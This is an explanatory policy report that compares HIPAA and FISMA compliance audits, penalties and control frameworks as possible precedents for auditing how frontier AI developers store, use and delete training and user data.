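# HIPAA and FISMA as precedents for auditing how AI developers handle data

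## What compliance audits check and what data AI developers hold

A compliance audit examines whether an organization meets the requirements of a law, a contract or a published standard. Two long-standing American laws show how such checks work in information security. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects patients' health information held by insurers, health care providers and their contractors. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) covers the information systems of federal agencies. Under both laws, organizations must put safeguards in place, someone checks them, and a public authority can respond if the safeguards fail.

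Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and operate AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They collect text and images from much of the public web, and users enter private information into their products every day. HIPAA and FISMA are possible precedents for verifying what these companies do with that data. How well the two laws fit depends on what an audit can establish and what data the companies hold.

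### The compliance cycle

Security regimes go through roughly the same steps in most industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, compares regimes in sectors including health care, nuclear power, chemicals and payment cards.

Lawmakers or regulators first decide which organizations the rules cover. These organizations are called regulated entities. The federal program for chemical plants, for example, applied only to sites with certain quantities of high-risk chemicals. Someone must then define the system boundary, and the assessment examines only the machines, software, people and data inside it.

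Security controls are specific safeguards, such as access limits, encryption or logging. Some regimes prescribe them in detail, while others set goals and let the organization choose how to meet them. The chemical rules set 18 such goals. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals, where controlling entry to the building makes more sense than fencing an open campus. Detailed rules are easier to test, but organizations may treat them as a mere checklist. Flexible rules suit varied sites better, but an assessor must judge whether the chosen safeguards are good enough.

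The assessor may be an employee, a government inspector or an outside firm (a third-party assessor). The assessor tests the controls by reading documents, visiting sites or scanning networks for known weaknesses. Someone then decides, based on the findings, whether to certify the organization, let the system run or require fixes first.

A system may change considerably within months of passing an assessment, so regimes add continuous monitoring, meaning repeated and often automated checks between full assessments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires its licensees to report security events and focuses inspections on licensees with recurring or serious events. The last step is enforcement, which can mean a repair plan, a fine, the loss of a contract or license, publication of the failure or, in the worst cases, criminal charges. A large change to the organization or its systems should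 start the cycle again.

### Audits, attestations, certificates and authorizations

An audit is the examination itself, though people use "audited" in several senses. Under the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the examiner must be qualified and must work methodically from evidence, looking at what the organization does and says as well as at its records and technology. The Defense Department, for example, at first let its contractors declare for themselves that they met its cybersecurity rules. According to Mitch and colleagues, auditors examined a sample in 2019 and found missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and poor protection of sensitive government information. Many contractors must now pass an independent assessment to win contracts.

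A SOC 2 report is an attestation report in which managers describe a system and assert that its controls work, and an auditor gives an opinion on the description and the controls. Software and cloud companies commonly offer these reports to customers. The reports follow criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, which is six to twelve months according to Deloitte's *Providing Assurance through SOC Reports*. The service provider ANS (2025), for instance, has a Type 2 report on its managed-service system.

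A buyer can easily assume that a SOC 2 report covers more than it does. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the examination generally covers the system or systems behind a service, which may be much less than the whole company. Managers may also choose to leave a supplier's services out of the system description. The report is meant for readers who already know the system and its risks, so the public seldom sees one.

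The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a certificate as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates itself. A manufacturer with a certificate for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, got it from an outside certification body. An accreditation body may have confirmed that the certifier follows international standards, but accreditation is optional.

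The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *authorization to operate* as a senior federal official's decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk to the agency, to individuals and to the nation. An official who signs one for a new benefits database accepts whatever risk remains after the agreed controls are applied, and may well do so after an assessor has found faults.

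Private certification does not settle whether an organization has complied with HIPAA. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, states in *Are we required to "certify" our organization's compliance with the standards* that HIPAA requires no certificate and that HHS recognizes no private ones. A clinic may still pay a firm to certify it, but HHS can later find that the clinic violated the security rule.

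### The data a frontier developer holds

Developers build AI models from training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The sources include OpenAI's web crawler, partners, private datasets, and data generated by other AI models. OpenAI also worked with vendors and experienced professionals to create examples of real office work, and it uses conversations in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex where users' settings allow.

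OpenAI filters this material to reduce personal information, but acknowledges in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that some may remain. The California disclosure dates the start of data collection to about 2018, while the European one gives March 2013 as the start of the period for crawled data. This discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI later acquiring older web archives. An outsider cannot tell from the documents, but an auditor with access to the company's records probably could.

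Deployment data is what users and customers send to a running model, along with its replies, logs and stored files. For business customers, this can include their clients' records. The amount grows as companies adopt AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, points out that an agent working across financial applications and internal documents may expose far more data than a conventional chatbot.

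| What the developer holds | Training or deployment data |
|---|---|
| Scraped and licensed text, images, audio and video | Training |
| Contractors' work | Training |
| User conversations | Deployment; also training where the user's settings allow |
| Uploaded files | Deployment; also training on the same terms |
| Business customers' records | Deployment; also training if the customer agrees |
| Safety-review logs | Deployment |
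| Model weights | Neither: training produces them, and they can retain traces of training data |

Brundage and colleagues put the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, in the same risk category as the theft of customer data.

One conversation can fall into several rows of the table, each with a different retention period. Under the consumer policy in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form in its training pipelines for up to five years. If an automated system flags a chat as a violation of the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety score for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same limits to flagged chats from business customers.

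The company responsible for handling the data can also depend on how a business accesses a model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor, the party that handles data on a customer's behalf, when a business uses Claude through Anthropic's own interface. Amazon is the processor when the business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, so an auditor who examined only Anthropic would miss that arrangement.

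### Three questions behind one certificate

Handling data well means keeping it secure from outsiders, using it only as promised, and deleting it when due. A customer who sees a certificate may conclude that a developer does all three, even if the audit did not check them all.

Security audits mostly address the first. SOC 2 criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only the common criteria, which deal with security, are required. The company chooses whether to include the others. The ANS report covers only security, which is acceptable, but a customer will learn little from it about whether ANS deletes personal data on time.

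A developer could keep every intruder out and still train on chats from users who had opted out. To check how a developer uses data, an auditor would have to trace it from the chat store into the training sets and find out which employees had looked at it. Some of this evidence exists. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a tamper-proof log of each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation. An auditor could compare the log with the company's rule that staff access such conversations only through a controlled path. But because the log covers only human access, it would not show whether an automated training job had copied the text.

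Deletion is harder to define, because a developer can erase a stored chat and still have a model that learned from it. Anthropic tells consumers that their data stays in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way. Some business customers have "zero data retention", under which Anthropic does not store their prompts and replies except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Even then, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated systems that look for misuse. Willing advises buyers to ask about metadata and telemetry as well.

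A developer may also have a security reason to keep data longer. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero retention. It argued that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt to try to get past the safeguards. Customers in regulated industries objected. Willing reported that by September 2 Anthropic had agreed to let eligible customers use its new Fable 5.1 model with zero retention until a replacement system was ready. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. A single Type 2 report on the six months from June through November would have to cover all these changes.

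### What a working regime needs

Mitch and colleagues identified four elements as critical to compliance in the regimes they compared, and found that security gaps were more frequent where one or more of these elements was weak. The same elements can be used to judge HIPAA, FISMA and any regime for AI developers.

- Institutional capacity is the authority, resources and expertise to run the regime. The electricity industry's standards body had no power to compel utilities, and some did not fully follow its rules, until Congress let it penalize them in 2005. HIPAA's regulator and FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, have both struggled with their workloads.
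- Security requirements state what organizations must protect and to what standard. They go stale: the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing or updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.
- Compliance verification is the means of finding out whether organizations meet the requirements. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools failed to detect known vulnerabilities consistently, and companies with serious weaknesses sometimes got certificates.
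- Enforcement gives organizations a reason to comply, through penalties, the withdrawal of benefits such as contracts, or public disclosure of violations.

The evidence is better on compliance than on security. There is little public data on how well organizations covered by regulation resist attacks, and Mitch and colleagues could not say which approaches protect best. Their cases include HIPAA and FedRAMP but not FISMA. They studied security, the first of the three questions, so a regime for AI developers would also need requirements and tests for data use and deletion.

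It is unclear how much of this model transfers to frontier AI developers. It assumes that the regulated organization and its systems stay the same long enough for an assessor to describe them and for others to rely on the description. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about frontier AI may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

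## HIPAA: security duties, audits and penalties

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 largely to help people keep their health insurance when they changed jobs and to simplify electronic claims. The act also required HHS to develop national standards for protecting health information, and most of what people now call HIPAA is in the rules that HHS wrote in response. The Privacy Rule, which HHS first published in 2000, limits how organizations may use and disclose health information. The Security Rule of 2003 requires them to safeguard the information they hold in electronic form.

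At first these rules applied only to covered entities. These are health plans, providers that transmit health information electronically in standard transactions such as insurance claims, and health care clearinghouses, which convert claims data from one format to another. Hospitals and pharmacies almost always qualify, but a therapist who takes only cash and never bills an insurer electronically may not. Whether the law protects information also depends on who holds it. A diagnosis in a hospital's files is protected health information, but the same diagnosis in the patient's own diary is not.

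Covered entities pass much of this information to business associates, such as billing companies, cloud hosts and law firms. HHS could originally regulate these contractors only indirectly, through their contracts with covered entities. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 applied the security duties and the penalties to them directly. HHS wrote this change into its regulations in 2013 and extended it to subcontractors further down the supply chain. An AI company that processes patient records for a hospital can be a business associate.

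The covered entity must still sign a contract with each business associate, and HHS does not let the associate offer a certificate instead. Among other things, the contract must require the associate to return or destroy the information when the work ends, if feasible.

### Risk analysis and safeguards

The Security Rule starts with a risk analysis, in which an organization finds all the electronic health information it creates, receives, maintains or transmits. It then identifies threats and weaknesses and rates each risk by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A small clinic might list its scheduling system, a billing laptop and a backup drive, and notice that an employee takes the laptop home every night. The organization must then reduce the risks to a "reasonable and appropriate" level, which is called risk management. The clinic might encrypt the laptop's disk or stop storing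 patient records on it.

The measures come under three headings:

- Administrative safeguards are policies and management duties. They include the risk analysis itself, staff training, a named security official and a plan for emergencies.
- Physical safeguards protect buildings, workstations and storage devices. An organization must, for example, have a policy for disposing of old hard drives.
- Technical safeguards are controls in the systems, such as individual user accounts, logs of activity and checks on the identity of anyone who asks for access.

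HHS labels some of the detailed measures "required" and others "addressable". Every organization must implement the required ones, such as a unique identifier for each user. It must also assess whether each addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own setting, and implement those that are. For the others, it must document why they are not and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. Encryption of stored records is addressable, so a hospital may lawfully leave a database unencrypted if it documents a good reason and protects the data in some other way. An assessor who finds an unencrypted database therefore has to judge the hospital's reasons.

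HIPAA requires a regulated entity to update its risk analysis after security incidents and when its operations or surroundings change. The entity must also periodically evaluate whether its policies and procedures still meet HIPAA's security requirements. According to HHS, the entity's own staff or an outside firm can do this evaluation, but there is no official HIPAA certification. In principle, these duties would suit a company whose systems change every month, but they depend on the company making the updates, and someone outside has to check whether it did.

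### Breach notification

HITECH added a duty to notify people when their information is breached. A breach is any acquisition, access, use or disclosure that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the security or privacy of the information. The duty covers only "unsecured" information, meaning information an outsider could read. A hospital that loses a properly encrypted laptop generally does not have to notify anyone, which is a strong practical reason to encrypt even though the Security Rule leaves some room not to.

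| Who must notify | Whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Business associate | The covered entity | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |
| Covered entity | Each affected person | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |
| Covered entity, breach of 500 or more people | HHS | At the same time as the affected people |
| Covered entity, smaller breach | HHS | Within 60 days after the end of the calendar year of discovery |
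| Covered entity, more than 500 residents of one state | News media there | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |

The first two periods can run one after the other. If the business associate is an independent contractor rather than the covered entity's agent, the covered entity's 60 days begin only when it learns of the breach. A patient might therefore hear about a stolen file almost four months after the contractor discovered the theft. Covered entities can negotiate shorter deadlines in their contracts.

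The letter to patients must describe the breach and the types of information involved, explain how patients can protect themselves and what the organization is doing about the breach, and give contact details.

### The federal audits

HITECH requires HHS to audit regulated entities periodically. The department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) conducts the audits, investigates complaints and imposes penalties. The audits began in 2012 with on-site reviews of 115 covered entities. In 2016 and 2017, OCR audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates.

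The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) describes the design of the second round of audits. OCR grouped covered entities by type, size, location and other traits, then used a randomized algorithm to select some from each group. The selected entities listed their contractors, and OCR chose business associates at random from the combined list. In these desk audits, each organization had ten business days to upload its policies and other evidence, which reviewers compared with a published protocol. After hearing the organization's response to a draft, reviewers rated each item from 1 (in compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt to comply).

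HHS regulates more than one million organizations under HIPAA, so the 207 audits reached fewer than one in 4,800 of them. OCR checked the security duties of only 104 audited organizations (63 covered entities and all 41 business associates). It examined the other 103, all covered entities, only on privacy and breach notices.

Although small, the random sample can still describe the industry, and it showed serious problems. Only 9 of the 63 covered entities (14 percent) and 7 of the 41 business associates (17 percent) substantially met the requirement for a risk analysis. No covered entity got the top rating. On risk management, 94 percent of covered entities and 88 percent of business associates fell short. With a sample of 63, the true share of covered entities meeting the risk analysis requirement could plausibly be about nine points higher or lower than 14 percent, so most would still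 fall short.

Some organizations sent irrelevant documents, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage. Others sent an outside company's template manual, with no sign that anyone had adapted or used it. Many had hired a firm to manage or perform the risk analysis, but the firm's work often failed the requirements too. Some believed that buying a security product satisfied the whole rule.

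Two of the failures are directly relevant to how well an audit describes a changing organization. Several providers submitted analyses prepared for a federal program promoting electronic health records. The system boundary in those analyses was too narrow, because it included only the certified records system and left out health information stored elsewhere. Another failure was that one organization had an appropriate risk management plan in 2013 but had not updated it since. But a small provider whose analysis was inadequate in 2010 had a much better one by 2013 and a comprehensive one by 2015.

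Organizations did much better on simple duties, such as meeting a deadline, than on duties that take judgment, which are harder to carry out and to audit. Of the 103 covered entities that OCR examined on privacy and breach notices, 71 percent sent breach notices on time, and nearly three quarters posted their privacy notice properly on their websites. But 67 percent left required content out of their breach letters, and 89 percent failed to show that they gave patients proper access to their own records.

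### What the audits missed

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) concluded that OCR had met its legal duty to conduct audits but had made them too narrow to assess how well organizations protected electronic records. OCR's protocol contained 180 requirements, but the 2016 and 2017 audits assessed only eight of them, and no single audit covered all eight. Two of the eight were administrative safeguards under the Security Rule (risk analysis and risk management). None was a physical or technical safeguard, so a hospital with excellent paperwork could have done well even if it had left a server open to the internet.

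OCR examined risk analysis and risk management again because its earlier audits and investigations had shown that organizations struggled with them. It also planned a smaller number of comprehensive on-site audits but never carried them out.

The follow-up was weaker than the audits. OCR found serious compliance problems at more than 70 organizations and opened compliance reviews, which are more formal inquiries, at three. It neither required audited organizations to fix the problems it found nor checked whether they had. The inspector general recommended that OCR set standards for correcting problems promptly, but OCR refused. It argued that HITECH lets an organization pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective plan, and that OCR has no power to seek a court order requiring fixes. It also described the audits as voluntary and meant to help, and feared that organizations would decline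 to take part if an audit could lead to penalties.

The inspector general replied that an organization that pays a penalty must still comply with the rules. That is surely right legally, but it does not give OCR the court order it says it lacks. Relying on volunteers may also have skewed the audit results. If badly run organizations were more likely to decline, the industry was in worse shape than the ratings suggest.

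By July 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General had closed all four of its recommendations. It recorded three as implemented: expanding the audits to include physical and technical safeguards, setting criteria for opening compliance reviews, and measuring whether the audits work. It closed the fourth, on correcting problems promptly, as unimplemented.

OCR mainly blamed a lack of money. It accepted the call for wider audits only on condition of appropriate funding, and said that Congress had repeatedly declined to provide the increases it requested. In an earlier review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, OCR had already explained that it had no appropriation for a permanent audit program. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2023, the complaints OCR received rose from 11,426 to 46,401 a year, while its investigators fell from 130 to 91, with only 60 in 2022. Complaints per investigator rose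 from about 88 to about 510 over the whole period, although the count includes civil rights complaints unrelated to HIPAA.

OCR conducted no audits between 2017 and the inspector general's report. It then began a new round of 50 covered entities and business associates, according to HHS's *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*. This round covers the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware, so it is better targeted than the last one, but less than a quarter of the size. HHS has promised an industry report once the audits are complete.

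### How penalties work

Most cases begin with a complaint or a breach. OCR opens a compliance review for every reported breach that affects 500 or more people, so it examines organizations mainly after something has gone wrong. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, OCR generally offers the organization a chance to comply voluntarily first. In more serious cases, it negotiates a settlement that includes a payment, a corrective action plan and a period of monitoring. If talks fail, it can impose a civil money penalty.

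The size of a penalty depends first on culpability. The eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* sets four tiers. The lowest applies when the organization did not know about the violation and could not have known about it with reasonable diligence. The second, "reasonable cause", applies when it knew or should have known but did not act with willful neglect, which is conscious failure to comply or reckless indifference. The top two tiers are for willful neglect and differ in whether the organization corrected the problem within 30 days.

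HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) raised the amounts to their current levels on January 28, 2026. The White House Office of Management and Budget explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that a government shutdown had left it without the price data for a further increase. There are two sets of annual caps on penalties for violations of the same provision in one calendar year. In 2019 HHS decided that it had misread HITECH and announced lower caps for the first three tiers, but it never changed the regulation. In *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026), Mercer called the continuing mismatch curious and asked for clarification. The last column of the table shows the 2019 caps as adjusted for inflation in The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Applies Inflation Increase to Penalties for HIPAA Violations* (2026).

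| Culpability | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Annual cap in the regulation | Annual cap under the 2019 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know | $145 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $36,505.50 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $146,053 |
| Willful neglect, corrected in 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $365,052 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

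Suppose a clinic operates without a risk analysis for 200 days of one calendar year, and OCR finds reasonable cause. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so there are 200 violations. The penalties would total 200 × $1,461 = $292,200 at the minimum rate and 200 × $73,011 = $14,602,200 at the maximum rate. The cap in the regulation would reduce the higher total to $2,190,294. But the cap under the 2019 policy is $146,053, which is below both totals, so the clinic would pay that amount.

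It would have reached that cap on the hundredth day. The remaining hundred days would add nothing to the penalty, which would increase again only in a new calendar year. OCR's finding about the clinic's state of mind matters far more than the length of the violation. If OCR found willful neglect that the clinic had failed to correct, the minimum penalty alone would reach the top cap on day 30, and the clinic would owe $2,190,294, about fifteen times as much.

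The clinic might also pay nothing. HHS cannot impose a penalty if there was no willful neglect and the organization fixed the problem within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. When HHS does set a penalty, it must consider the number of people affected, the harm, and the organization's record and finances.

Because the caps apply separately to each provision and each year, a large case can cost much more than a single cap. The insurer Anthem paid $16 million in 2018 to settle a case over a breach affecting nearly 79 million people, or about 20 cents a person. A payment of that size could seriously hurt a rural hospital but would have little effect on a frontier AI developer.

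### The M.D. Anderson appeal

A federal appeals court exposed further weaknesses in the penalty system in January 2021. In 2012 and 2013, the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had lost control of three unencrypted devices that together held information on nearly 35,000 people. A thief took a laptop from a faculty member's home, and a trainee and a visiting researcher each lost a USB drive. HHS imposed a penalty of $4,348,000, and the center lost two appeals inside the department before it went to the Fifth Circuit.

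The court vacated the penalty as arbitrary, capricious and contrary to law. It gave four reasons.

The first concerned encryption. HHS had treated the unencrypted devices as proof of a violation, but the Security Rule requires only "a mechanism" to encrypt data. M.D. Anderson had one, with a written policy, encryption tools for employees and training in how to use them. The court held that the rule did not require the mechanism to work every time.

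HHS had also charged the center with disclosing the information. The court read "disclosure" as an affirmative act that releases information to someone outside the organization, which does not include losing a device to a thief. It also objected that HHS had not penalized other organizations that lost unencrypted devices in similar circumstances. HHS had also used the wrong annual caps, as it admitted in the 2019 policy, and by the time of the appeal it was asking for only $450,000.

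The decision binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but its reasoning about mechanisms matters elsewhere. An organization may satisfy a flexible rule with a sensible program that still fails to protect the device that gets stolen. A rule requiring AI developers to have "a mechanism" for deleting user data would have the same weakness, since a developer could comply while copies survived in places the mechanism missed.

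Nine days before the ruling, Congress amended HITECH to give organizations another way to reduce a penalty. HHS must consider whether an organization had recognized security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include practices based on NIST's cybersecurity guidance and on guidelines that HHS developed with the health industry. An organization that can demonstrate them may get a lower fine, an early and favorable end to an audit, or milder settlement terms. This encourages organizations to do more than the Security Rule requires, and the 12-month test should discourage them from assembling a program after a breach. A company that often replaces its systems could still qualify, but it would need evidence that the same practices had covered each new system from the start.

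### Whether enforcement reduces breaches

The available figures do not show whether enforcement has worked. Reported breaches affecting 500 or more people rose by 87 percent between 2016 and 2022, and smaller ones by 10 percent, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. OCR attributed most of the large breaches reported in 2023 to hacking. But ransomware became a much larger criminal business in those years, more records moved online, and nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without HIPAA, so the increases do not show that enforcement failed. OCR's claim that large breach reports had risen by 35,950 percent since 2010 is even less helpful, because the starting count was two reports.

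A better test would compare similar organizations that did and did not face an audit or a penalty, and follow both groups for several years. OCR was in a good position to try this after 2017 because it had chosen organizations at random, but it did not monitor the results of its audits. It later prepared a 41-question survey for the participants, including questions about what they had changed after the audits. HHS promised not to use the answers for enforcement, which should encourage honesty. Still, a survey sent seven years later measures what people remember and are willing to report, and cannot show whether their systems became harder to break into.

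The audits do give good evidence that a legal duty with a small chance of inspection did not produce widespread compliance. More than a decade after the Security Rule took effect, most of the organizations sampled had not properly met its first requirement.

### The delayed Security Rule

At the end of 2024, HHS proposed an overhaul of the Security Rule that would replace much of its flexibility with specific duties. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* lists among these duties encryption, multifactor authentication and network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Every year, organizations would have to have testers try to break into their systems and would have to test their incident response plans. They would also need verification from business associates that the required technical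 safeguards were in place, whereas today a signed contract is usually enough.

The proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable measures, with limited exceptions. That would remove the main difficulty in the M.D. Anderson case, because HHS could ask whether a device was encrypted rather than whether the hospital had a mechanism for encrypting it. Organizations would also have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how health information moves through their networks, which are much the same documents an auditor of an AI developer would want. They would have to update both at least once a year and whenever a relevant change occurred.

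OCR received nearly 5,000 comments. In December 2025 the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, which represents hospital technology chiefs, and more than 100 health systems and other provider organizations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal. They objected to substantial new costs and to deadlines they considered unreasonable. HHS itself estimated that the proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year. A small rural hospital may have neither the money nor the staff for yearly break-in tests, and some old medical devices cannot easily support encryption. But the current rule lets organizations use their own judgment, and that has worked poorly, at least in the audits.

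HHS has moved the planned date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish at least part of the overhaul, and suspects that HHS will keep the less controversial proposals that reduce risk the most. For now, organizations can decide for themselves whether to encrypt stored patient records, as long as they document their reason.

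## FISMA: control lists, authorization and yearly evaluation

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) required every federal agency to run a program for protecting its information and systems. In December 2014 Congress revised the law as the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, also called FISMA. According to *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), a report from the Treasury Department's Office of Inspector General, the revision strengthened continuous monitoring. It also required agencies to report major incidents to Congress, including how many people a breach of personal information affected.

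Under FISMA, an agency must protect its own systems and any system that a contractor runs on its behalf. If a company operates a benefits agency's call-center database, the agency must make sure the database meets federal requirements, usually by writing them into the contract. FISMA does not cover the company's other products.

Four bodies do most of the work of running the regime:

- OMB sets security policy and oversees how agencies carry it out.
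- NIST writes the standards and the lists of security controls.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies defend their networks. It also issues binding operational directives, which order agencies to deal with particular weaknesses.
- Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside agencies, evaluate each agency's security program every year or hire an outside auditor to do it.

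### From preparation to monitoring

NIST's Risk Management Framework takes a system through seven steps.

1. **Prepare.** The agency names the people responsible, decides how much risk it will tolerate and draws the system boundary.
2. **Categorize.** Officials rate how much harm would follow if someone exposed the information, altered it or made it unavailable.
3. **Select.** The agency takes the standard list of controls for that rating, called a baseline, adjusts it to the system and records the result in a security plan.
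4. **Implement.** Engineers and managers put the controls in place.
5. **Assess.** An assessor tests the controls and reports the weaknesses.
6. **Authorize.** A senior official reads the security plan, the assessor's findings and a dated list of planned repairs, known as a plan of action and milestones. The official then grants or refuses an authorization to operate.
7. **Monitor.** The agency tracks changes to the system, retests controls and keeps the official informed. The official can withdraw the authorization if the risk becomes too great.

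At the sixth step, a named official must accept a system's risk in writing before the system runs under FISMA. HIPAA has no real equivalent, so a hospital can start using a new records system without this written acceptance. For commercial cloud services, agencies rely on a shared program, FedRAMP, for much of the assessment.

### Rating a chatbot's stored conversations

Suppose a benefits agency runs a chatbot and stores its conversations with citizens, who type in their Social Security numbers, incomes and illnesses. The agency would rate the system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability under FIPS 199, NIST's categorization standard.

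A leak could expose thousands of people to identity theft. That is serious harm, so confidentiality is moderate. If someone altered the stored chats, employees might be misled, but the official claim files are in another system, so integrity is low. If the chats went offline for a day, people could telephone instead, so availability is low too. The overall rating is the highest of the three:

max(moderate, low, low) = moderate

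| Overall rating | Expected harm from a failure | Controls in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 149 |
| Moderate | Serious | 287 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 370 |

The counts include control enhancements, NIST's term for additions to a basic control. The baselines draw on a much larger catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which addresses threats such as hostile attacks, human error and natural disasters. Because the chats contain personal information, the agency would also apply a separate privacy baseline.

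A single moderate rating therefore adds 138 controls to the low baseline. If the chatbot served people hiding from violent partners, a leaked address could get someone killed. Confidentiality would then be rated high, and the system would need the high baseline of 370 controls.

The agency that does the rating also pays for the controls, so it has some incentive to rate low. The rating measures only harm, so a database that changes once a year and an AI system that changes every week get the same baseline if a failure of either would hurt people equally. The agency has to account for the difference later, when it adjusts the controls and decides how often to retest them.

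### Testing the chatbot's logs

One control in all three baselines is event logging, which NIST labels AU-2. The agency must choose which events the system will record, explain why those events would be enough for a later investigation, and review the choice regularly. Suppose the chatbot's security plan promises to record every occasion on which an employee opens a stored conversation. NIST's assessment guide gives the assessor three methods for checking this:

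- *Examine.* The assessor reads the logging policy and the system's settings, then looks at a sample of real log entries to see whether they show who opened which conversation and when.
- *Interview.* The assessor asks the administrators who reviews the log, how often, and what they did about the last suspicious entry.
- *Test.* The assessor opens a conversation from a test account and checks whether an entry appears. A thorough assessor might also try to open one through a backup tool, or to delete the entry afterwards.

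If no entry appears, the assessor marks that part of the control "other than satisfied" and the agency adds the fault to its plan of action. This test provides much stronger evidence than the documents uploaded for OCR's HIPAA desk audits.

But the agency chose which events to log. If its plan lists only access by employees, the log will miss automated copying, and the system might still pass. Anthropic's log of its human reviewers would have the same gap. The assessor could object to the agency's reasons for leaving out automated jobs, but an assessor used to ordinary databases may not think to do so.

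### How inspectors general score an agency

The inspector general judges the agency's whole security program, usually by examining a sample of its systems. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) sets out five maturity levels for this evaluation.

| Level | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | No formal policies; employees react to problems as they come up |
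| 2. Defined | Written policies that employees do not follow consistently |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Consistent practice, but few measures of whether it works |
| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency measures how well its practices work and changes them accordingly |
| 5. Optimized | Practices are routine throughout the agency, which updates them regularly as threats, technology and its own needs change |

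OMB considers Level 4 effective. An inspector general may still rate a program effective at a lower level if that level suits the agency's mission, resources and risks. The evaluator scores 20 core metrics and five supplemental ones, grouped under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and averages the results. OMB had planned to revise the metrics for fiscal year 2026, but in March 2026 inspectors general were told to reuse the 2025 set.

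The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council, a tiny agency that Congress created after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, shows how the scoring works. Its office system has no network servers and consists of laptops on a leased wireless connection. An outside auditor scored the six functions on the core metrics, and the average was:

(4 + 3.8 + 4.13 + 4 + 3.5 + 3.5) ÷ 6 = 3.82

That is below Level 4, and OMB strongly encourages evaluators to concentrate on the core metrics. But the supplemental metrics averaged 4.22, and the auditor put the council at Level 4 overall. Treasury OIG published ratings of "effective" for all six functions, including respond and recover, which had scored only 3.5. The ratings are probably fair for a system of a few laptops, but this discretion means that two agencies with the same rating may have quite different scores.

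### Recent results

Most large agencies failed their yearly FISMA evaluations in 2021 and 2022. According to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*, inspectors general rated 18 of 23 Cabinet departments and major independent agencies "not effective" in 2021 and 15 in 2022. The ratings were compared by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Officials credited success to committed leaders, good internal communication and centralized policies, Executive Gov reported.

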